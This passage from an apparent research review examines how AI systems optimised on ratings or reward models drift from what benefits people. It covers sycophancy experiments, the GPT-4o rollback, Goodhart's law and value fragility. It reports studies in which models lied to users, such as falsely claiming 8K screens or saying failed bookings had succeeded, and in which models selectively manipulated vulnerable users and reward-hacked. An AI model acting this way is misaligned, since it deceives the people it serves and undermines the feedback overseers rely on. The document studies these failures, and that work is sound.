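Liang and colleagues scored utility as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, calculated as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. An operator who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants, but customers of the first one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues' model excludes this result because it assumes that users foresee what a visit will bring. These customers could not, because the assistant was their only source of information and it had learned to mislead them. In one example, it falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution.

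Ratings given after the outcome work better because they remove the reward for false promises. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the customer expect a good result, whether or not it arrives. False promises cannot improve an outcome that is simulated separately from the conversation. The method suits shopping, where a fact shows within days whether the customer got a good result. The consequences of advice about a career or a marriage would be much harder to simulate. Since the researchers told participants what to look for, all of the loss in this experiment was measurement loss.

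### Feedback from users

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators, but companies can also learn from their own users, for example by counting thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those ratings.

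Within a few rounds, the model behaved badly in ways that raised its score. When a booking tool failed, it either told users, who could not check, that their booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit a theft and rewarded encouragement, it encouraged them. In a further test, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and these users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

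An average satisfaction score would hide this harm, because 98 per cent of users would have nothing to complain about. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too. Adding safety examples to the training helped little. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent most real users, and that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that such feedback is plausible for a small minority of users, and that a small minority was enough to produce the harm.

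In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

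Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. It began to withdraw it within days. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

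This is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a large company about its own product, but poor evidence about the size of the loss, because OpenAI's account includes no measure of how users fared. The episode also shows how quickly a company can correct such a mistake once it accepts that something is wrong. A few people's judgement was more reliable than the data from users, and OpenAI said it would be willing to block future launches on the basis of such judgement even when the metrics looked good.

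### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots agree with users and how this affects them. They put more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers in 51 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates may not apply to current products.

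Three experiments with 2,405 people compared sycophantic replies with replies that challenged the user. In two of them, participants read about an imaginary dispute as if it were their own. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
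| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label made a significant difference, so telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them. Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on their ratings would reward sycophancy, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the work that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher, both for an imagined dispute and in the live chats.

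It is less clear how much of this counts as a loss by the participants' own standards. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, though their verdicts probably reflect American norms. The live chats had no outside verdict, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The percentages also compare an agreeing chatbot with a challenging one, so part of each gap could come from the challenging chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments recorded what people intended to do when asked straight afterwards, and did not track whether they apologised.

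Still, a person who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants an outside view. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants trusted these replies more, although a user who knew this would have good reason to trust them less.

### Wanting a companion and benefiting from one

The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments all gave their verdicts after a single encounter, but people's opinion of a chatbot can change as they get to know it, especially if it acts like a friend. To study this, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one chatbot by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, at different strengths, in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and talked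 about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet those who talked to warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (about 6 points each). Sadness at parting grew over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined.

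After four weeks, participants given the warm versions scored no better than those given the cold versions on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). On loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. The warm versions did lift people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect also faded. Participants assigned emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD). This difference probably arose because political conversations helped a little. Emotional health in the emotional group was about the same as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, though this comparison was not randomised and is therefore weaker evidence.

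Most people's responses were not worrying. About 45 per cent came to like the chatbot more and want it more, and another 32 per cent either lost interest in it or liked it more without becoming attached. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. For warm versions combined with emotional conversations, the figure is one in 11. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of warmth.

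Regular users of companion apps often report benefits. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions thought the relationship was good for them. One said her companion had made her more emotionally stable and helped her keep taking her medication. Another used a companion for support between therapy sessions. One participant did not know whether the AI had given the right answer or only the one the participant wanted to hear, but felt helped either way.

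These people chose their companions and stayed with them long enough to be interviewed, so they probably benefit more than the average user. That is no reason to dismiss their accounts, since an average effect of zero is compatible with real gains for some people and losses for others. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in such relationships, suggests that the same system could produce both by intensifying whatever emotional state a user brings to it. It also describes earlier findings on wellbeing as contradictory. Some of that research links companion chatbots to lower wellbeing, but lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot, so this link does not show that the chatbot made them lonely.

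### When the system changes the preference

In Kirk and colleagues' study, a month with a warm chatbot increased participants' taste for AI companionship rather than just revealing it. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Participants who used warm versions also became more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. If an operator scores a chatbot by how much people want it, the chatbot can score higher by changing what they want.

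This is a harder problem than the false claims about televisions. A customer who learns that her new screen is not 8K can see that her earlier rating was a mistake, given what she already wanted. No similar discovery would show a person that she is wrong to want a companion. Before the month began she might have preferred not to become attached, and afterwards she might be glad that she did. Her attachment then counts as a loss only if it is judged by her earlier wishes. Asking what she would want on reflection helps only if she would reach the same answer before and after the month.

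If an operator asked people each day how engaging they found the warm chatbot, most of its advantage would disappear within a month. An operator who counted return visits or measured people's desire for more would tend to favour it for longer. Waiting before collecting feedback can therefore reduce the loss, provided that the operator collects engagement ratings.

Real people changed in Kirk and colleagues' British trial while using a chatbot that stayed the same, whereas Williams and colleagues' simulations changed the model but kept the types of user fixed. Neither study tested people and model changing in response to each other, as could happen in a commercial system that keeps retraining on its users. The results make such a feedback loop plausible, but they do not show how far it would go or whether people would eventually lose interest and end it.

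### From effect sizes to shares of value

None of these results can be converted into a share of the best feasible future. A standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another, and a scale based on it has no maximum. Suppose the best possible app would improve users' mood by 0.1 SD in one world and by 3 SD in another. Leaving Facebook could have the same small benefit in both worlds, even though today's app would be much further from the best possible one in the second. To measure the shortfall, researchers would have to compare today's feeds with the best possible ones, but so far they have compared them only with a chronological feed or with no feed at all.

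The shopping experiment does have a fixed maximum, because a perfect assistant would lead each customer to the cheapest suitable product whenever there was one. Its result is therefore a share of achievable value, but only for the purchase of a television. The experiment takes the customer's requirement as given, so it cannot measure whether buying a television was a good use of the money.

The considered judgements in these studies are also a much less demanding standard than idealised value. They come from people who had a few more minutes to think, learned one more fact or spent a few weeks away from the platform. In common-sense utopia, where people own digital minds as software, users would be content and would stand by their choices after this much reflection. A similar study would therefore measure almost no loss, even if the treatment of the digital minds made that future far worse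 than it could have been.

The optimisation in these cases was fairly weak as well. Twitter's ranking could choose only among tweets that people had already written, and OpenAI added one reward signal to several others and withdrew the resulting model within days. Even so, what users approved of diverged from what benefited them. The gap under much stronger optimisation would depend on the size and frequency of the measure's errors in extreme cases, which a survey of today's users cannot sample.

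## What stronger optimisation does to an imperfect objective

A proxy can closely match what people want in everyday use and still fail when a system optimises it strongly. Optimisation is stronger when the system searches through more options, or when training moves its behaviour further from where it started. The effect on value depends on how the proxy's errors relate to what people want.

### Four kinds of failure

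The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

Regressional failure occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get better players than a team that picks at random, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one.

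In extremal failure, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the normal relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example. A chatbot has three possible answers to a question, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent. The proxy correctly scores the first above the second, so it looks informative, but the rare third answer scores highest because of an irrelevant feature. Average quality is 0.74 before optimisation. A chatbot that maximises the proxy always gives the third answer, so quality falls to 0.4.

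Causal failure happens when the proxy accompanies the goal but does not produce it. People who enjoy a video often comment on it, but prompting them to comment will not make them enjoy it more. Adversarial failure happens when other people exploit the proxy for their own aims. Once video makers learn that a feed rewards comments, some will make videos that start arguments to get more of them.

### When the error is random noise

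The simplest case of regressional failure has an exact solution. Suppose each option has a true value V and a proxy score V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A system picks the option with the highest proxy score from n options.

A high score reflects both true value, V, and error, E. Because V and E vary equally, an option with score u has an average true value of u/2. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of n scores averages √2 × m, where m is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring option has an average true value of half that, which is m/√2, or about 0.71m. Choosing by V directly would yield an average of m, so choosing by score captures about 71 per cent of the available gain, however many options the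 system searches.

| Options searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if picking by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Stronger optimisation always helps in this example, although the absolute shortfall grows from 0.45 to 1.42. The percentage captured equals the correlation between the proxy and true value, so it would be only 32 per cent if the error were three times as spread out as the value. These are percentages of the gain over an average option, not of the value of the best feasible future.

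*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' theorem. A designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can halve every score to get an accurate forecast. But this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system still picks the same option. The correction prevents disappointment, but the designer needs a better measure to recover the missing 29 per cent.

### When errors can be enormous

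This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Suppose instead that the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among a million options, the largest error will be around 1,000, while the largest true value is still about 5. The highest-scoring option will almost always have a huge error, and since errors are unrelated to value, it will be barely better on average than an option picked at random. A small search does some good, because the errors are then small enough for true value to affect the ranking. As the search grows, the gain shrinks towards zero.

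Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Their optimiser picks at random among options whose proxy score is at least t, and optimisation gets stronger as t rises. They show that the average true value of the chosen option returns to the average over all options as t goes to infinity, under these conditions:

- V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean.
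- E is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost certainly responsible. Formally, P(E₁ + E₂ > x)/P(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- Extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(E > t) approaches 0.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation ends up achieving nothing. Independent errors cannot make the chosen option worse than average, because a higher true value still improves an option's chance of selection.

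Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the errors are independent of value, larger errors become rare fast enough, as with a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the chosen option grows without limit as optimisation strengthens. Two proxies could therefore look equally accurate when tested on ordinary options but give opposite results under strong optimisation.

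AI developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. If the original model occasionally produces answers with enormous scores, a trained model could produce those answers slightly more often. This can raise the average score without limit while barely increasing the divergence, and true value may not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. They think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would keep growing, which could still produce real improvement.

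Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models (the scoring functions developers use in RLHF), with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for answers written by another chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found none that scored high enough to exploit in this way. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed. It doesn't show whether the errors were independent of value, and they think the errors probably were not.

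*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the effect of further optimisation depends decisively on the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Value can fall below its starting point if, for example, the proxy improves at the expense of something it does not measure.

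### When the proxy leaves something out

Suppose Maria, the nurse with the video app, spends a fraction a of her evening on videos and the remaining fraction b on sleep, so a + b = 1. If the app is optimised only for a and has complete control, it will push a to 1. The loss depends on how the two goods combine.

| Fraction spent on videos | Share of best value if value is √a + √b | Share of best value if value is ab | Shortfall if value is log a + log b |
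|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 89% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 77% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 71% | 0% | Unlimited |

In the square-root case, each good has value on its own. The best evening is worth 2 × √½, or about 1.41, and an evening of nothing but videos is worth 1. In the product case, neither good is worth anything without the other. In the logarithmic case, the value of the evening falls without limit as sleep approaches zero, however much video Maria watches. If she starts with a tenth of her evening on videos, the app at first improves her evening in all three cases, then makes it worse.

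The 71 per cent in the square-root case applies when the proxy omits one good out of two. If value were the sum of the square roots of L goods and the proxy were the same sum over only J of them, the optimiser would capture √(J/L) of the best value. It would capture half if the proxy counted one good in four, and a tenth if it counted one in a hundred. Even the square-root value function can produce a large loss if the proxy leaves out enough goods.

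Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general theorem about omitted goods. People in their model care about L attributes of the world, and a robot's objective mentions fewer than L of them. The theorem assumes the following:

- People's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses up more of them.
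- The objective is continuous, increases with every attribute it mentions, and never changes.
- The robot keeps going until it has raised the objective as far as it can.

Each attribute also has a minimum level. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of them slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute it does count, and get a higher score.

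This result may be tolerable if the floor is. To show that it can be terrible, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for any utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If both hold, the robot's optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, whatever u one picks.

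The proof starts with the feasible states that have utility of at least u. Because they form a closed and bounded set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can take a little more from an omitted attribute, if the floor allows it, and give it to one that the proxy includes. The new state scores higher than every state with utility of at least u, so a robot that maximises its score must end up with utility below u. Since the argument works for any u, the result can be arbitrarily bad if the floor is low enough.

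Compactness rules out cases where one good can replace another indefinitely. If the value of Maria's evening were a + b, she would lose nothing by giving up sleep for videos. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without compactness, a robot could maximise some incomplete objective while repeatedly returning to states of acceptable utility.

The floor condition fails in the square-root case. Maria cannot sleep for less than zero hours, and an evening with no sleep is still worth 1, so cutting her sleep cannot lower her utility below 1. The product case has the same floor, but an evening with no sleep is worth zero. Value drops without limit as sleep approaches its floor only in the logarithmic case.

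Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing, but tells the system to maximise only two of these. Whichever two the designer picks, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The final loss is still moderate, because utility in this example is the sum of the four attributes, so setting one to zero removes only what it was contributing. The squares of the attributes can add up to no more than 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises the sum of two attributes, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, or about 71 per cent of the maximum.

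The theorem therefore shows that optimising an incomplete objective eventually does harm. How much harm it does depends on how bad the omitted attributes can get and how much the system controls. A video app can make Maria lose a night's sleep, but a system that ran the whole economy could pollute the air enough to kill people.

### What happens to reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises a chatbot too hard against a reward model. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between answers, optimised a chatbot against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

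The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the system generated n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the chatbot itself, they found R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

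Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because under such noise the true score should keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error was also present. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it did not make the proxy a better guide. Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

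*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment to measure how the amount of comparison data affects true reward. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies from the newer Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, and generated up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest true reward the system could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, and both fitted far better than M or √M.

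Aouad and colleagues derive the same pattern from a model in which a system chooses among normally distributed options. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 per cent. A developer who sets K well above log M risks optimising the proxy's mistakes, and setting it well below wastes information.

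Mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated what happens when a proxy ranks some answers in reverse order. If it reverses the best ones, quality looks fine under light optimisation and then collapses, even if the proxy is right about most answers. If it ranks the top 10 per cent correctly but misjudges the rest, quality soon approaches the ideal, because optimisation concentrates on the top answers.

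Zhang and colleagues used this result to improve training. They had GPT-4.1 write a marking scheme for each question, then refine it by studying what separated one excellent answer from another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well on these schemes and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. On finance questions, its win rate was 37 per cent with the initial schemes and 50 per cent with the refined ones. On health questions, it rose from 22 to 34 per cent. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so the result shows better agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's.

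True quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly and optimisation does no damage. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline first and improve later, depending on which behaviours the error favours. Even so, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimisation in RLHF, in direct training on comparisons, and in systems that select among finished answers.

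Aouad et al. and Zhang et al. both used models much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, and both used an AI model in place of human judges. Their experiments are good evidence about how optimisation exploits a learned score, but they don't measure how much value today's chatbots lose, because the "true" score is also a proxy for what people want.

### What limits the loss, and at what cost

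An objective that counted everything people care about, in the right proportions, would remove the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a designer would have to supply for a highly capable system to be safe. The bound is a number reflecting how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, divided by the chance that even a capable system can bring about any particular outcome. It rises as that chance falls, because a designer who cannot predict which outcomes will be possible has to provide for many of them.

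If, to use invented figures, safety requires an average reward of 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary goal would give about 0.001, the designer needs at least about 4 bits divided by the chance that the most attainable outcome is possible. If that chance is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. At one in a trillion, it is half a terabyte. How alarming the result is therefore depends on one's estimate of attainability. The result also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting a system generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But people's values have more structure than that, since someone who objects to one kind of cruelty will usually object to others that look quite different.

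A less demanding option is to require the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to keep the omitted attributes at their starting levels. A suitable objective over the remaining attributes then matches true utility exactly. However, the omitted attributes cannot improve, and a designer would have to protect them without being able to list them.

**Revisable objectives.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people replace the objective at regular intervals. People choose the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources needed to improve them. If the robot wastes nothing, small improvements in the objective then also improve true utility. When people's priorities change, they issue a new objective. In Maria's case, the app would start counting sleep once she became short of it. If the robot also holds unmentioned attributes constant, and people always choose the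 most and least pressing attributes for the next objective, the process converges on the best possible state.

The guarantee requires the robot to move slowly enough for people to notice changes and respond, which gives up some of the benefit of a fast system. The robot also must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective. The equivalent in chatbot training is to keep collecting human feedback on the latest model's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as costly and slow, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that each round of retraining brings a smaller gain.

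**Uncertainty about the objective.** A system can consider several possible objectives instead of optimising only one. Suppose Maria's app assigns a 90 per cent probability to value being log a, and 10 per cent to it being log a + log b. To maximise expected value, it would leave one-eleventh of her evening for sleep. If sleep does matter, the loss falls from unlimited to about 1.1. With square roots instead of logarithms, the same uncertainty would leave only 1 per cent of the evening for sleep, and raise the share of achievable value captured from 71 to 77 per cent. Uncertainty helps most where a mistake would be most serious, but only if the system considers the true objective. If the app's designers never thought of sleep, the app would still give it no weight.

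Developers can approximate this by training several reward models and trusting a score less when the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. But reward models trained on similar data can agree on the same mistake. A very cautious system may also reject good options merely because they are unfamiliar. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that existing remedies typically need extra data, models or stages of training, and proposes a method that allows for errors in the objective.

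**Mild optimisation.** A system can also stop short of the highest score. The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, takes the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the trusted source, which limits the risk from disastrous actions that the source would rarely take.

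Suppose true value and error are again independent and normal, but one option in 10,000 is a disaster that the proxy scores very highly.

| How the system chooses | Average true value if it avoids disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 1 in 100 |
| Highest score among a million | 3.4 | Almost certain |

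A quantiliser that chooses from the top 1 per cent of options gives up nearly half of the benefit that maximising would bring if there were no disasters. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a disaster would be. The design also relies on its source of options. If that source often produces harmful options, the quantiliser can make the harm up to 1/q times as likely, where q is the fraction of options it chooses from.

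Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' law. Even if a proxy contains very little information about what people want, optimising it weakly can do better than the best policy that ignores that information. The proof requires some of those uninformed policies to turn out better than others. A good stopping point therefore exists for a suitably chosen proxy, but a developer who cannot observe true value would still struggle to find it.

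### When the proxy is what people actually want

These results compare a measure with a true objective, so they apply most directly to measurement loss. Applying them to preference loss requires treating people's actual preferences as the proxy and their idealised preferences as the target. A civilisation with better technology can choose among more futures, so it optimises its preferences harder, and any mistakes in those preferences could matter more.

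The noise model transfers poorly to human preferences because its 71 per cent figure depends on errors that are independent of value and follow a bell curve, whereas people's mistakes are systematic. It is also unknown how the gap between actual and idealised preferences behaves at the extremes, because experiments on people's second thoughts have covered only ordinary choices, such as lotteries, jobs and television sets. Extremal failure is the relevant worry because futures full of digital minds, or of entertainment far more absorbing than any today, are outside that range.

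The model of omitted goods transfers better, but people's preferences usually undervalue a good instead of ignoring it. Suppose Maria gives sleep half the weight she would on reflection, and a helper satisfies her actual preferences perfectly. With the square-root function, she gets 95 per cent of the best value. With the product, if her actual preferences are log a + ½ log b, she gets 89 per cent. If she gives sleep a tenth of its proper weight, these figures fall to 77 and 33 per cent. Complete omission gave 71 per cent and zero, so in the product case even a small weight on sleep preserves a good deal of value.

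Some goods may receive no weight. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia who regard digital minds as software give those minds' interests no weight, and the self-interested bargainers Christiano described give none to creating happy people. The omitted-attribute argument applies fully here, and the size of the loss depends on the floor. The floor may be neutral if the digital minds only miss out on happiness, but it could be far worse if they can suffer. The theorem takes the list of valuable attributes as given, so it can't be used to determine whether digital minds' interests belong on that list.

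People can also revise their preferences, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed objective. If they notice that something they had neglected is disappearing, they may start to value it and ask for it back. This resembles the revisable objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and it likewise requires that changes be slow enough to notice and that people remain able to change course. A system can undermine this correction by altering its users' preferences, as the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial did when they increased people's appetite for AI companionship. The correction also fails if the people who would object never come into existence.

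In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish a disaster from a missed opportunity by comparing an outcome with two reference points. Baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the AI system. Orthogonal value is that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and it is usually far lower. The present world is much better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter, partly because people have long worked to improve it and partly because they evolved to suit it. People's actual preferences helped to produce that world, so a system that served those preferences would have much better guidance than one with an arbitrary goal.

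A civilisation can avoid catastrophe in this sense and still lose nearly all achievable value, as common-sense utopia does on some moral views. A theorem that optimisation makes things worse than they were at the start would not apply to a civilisation that keeps improving but misses most of the value it could have had.

These models also assume that the target is a definite function, which it may not be if some values are incommensurable. The choice of function can decide the answer in advance, since a square root implies a mild loss and a logarithm implies an unlimited one. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly complains that research on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, does not address which models would be informative about extinction-level outcomes. The value fragility thesis needs evidence that idealised value behaves more like the product than the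 square root, and that actual preferences leave out something essential.

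## Whether slightly wrong values lead to nearly worthless outcomes

When Maria's app ignored sleep, she lost from 29 per cent to all of the evening's value, depending on whether videos had any worth without sleep. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human values contain several goods, and that losing any one of them would remove almost all value. He claimed that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it has a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is anything that steers events towards some outcomes and away from others, such as a society or an AI. Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

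Yudkowsky thought that losing certain single parts of human values would destroy all value, but that losing others would not. He would welcome a galaxy of nonhuman beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, though he thought it would come about only if someone with values like ours wanted it.

A civilisation that served people's actual, unreflective preferences would inherit a good deal from human morals, so it might escape Yudkowsky's thesis as he stated it. It would be less likely to escape a broader version, on which strong optimisation for slightly wrong values generally leads to an almost worthless outcome. Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, thinks readers of Yudkowsky easily come away with the broader version. Carlsmith quotes a supporting remark that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the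 value created by an AI that followed it would fall rapidly.

### How the argument works

The argument starts from the idea that people value many things for their own sake, which *Complexity of value* defends using a list of such things by the philosopher William Frankena. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have no reason to protect freedom, even though freedom often makes people happy. The agent would look for whatever arrangement produced the most happiness, and that would be a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, which wouldn't need freedom.

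Yudkowsky then imagines minds that have almost every human value but lack one:

- Without boredom, a mind might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.
- Without a concern for reality, it might enjoy the feelings of discovery, love and friendship while discovering nothing and befriending nobody.
- Without a concern for conscious experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether this was possible.

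He also argues that nothing would restore the missing value. An intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, because an efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful, then repeats the best option it has found. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake. A mind without that desire would not regard its absence as a mistake, so nobody will try to bring it back once those who have it lose all influence.

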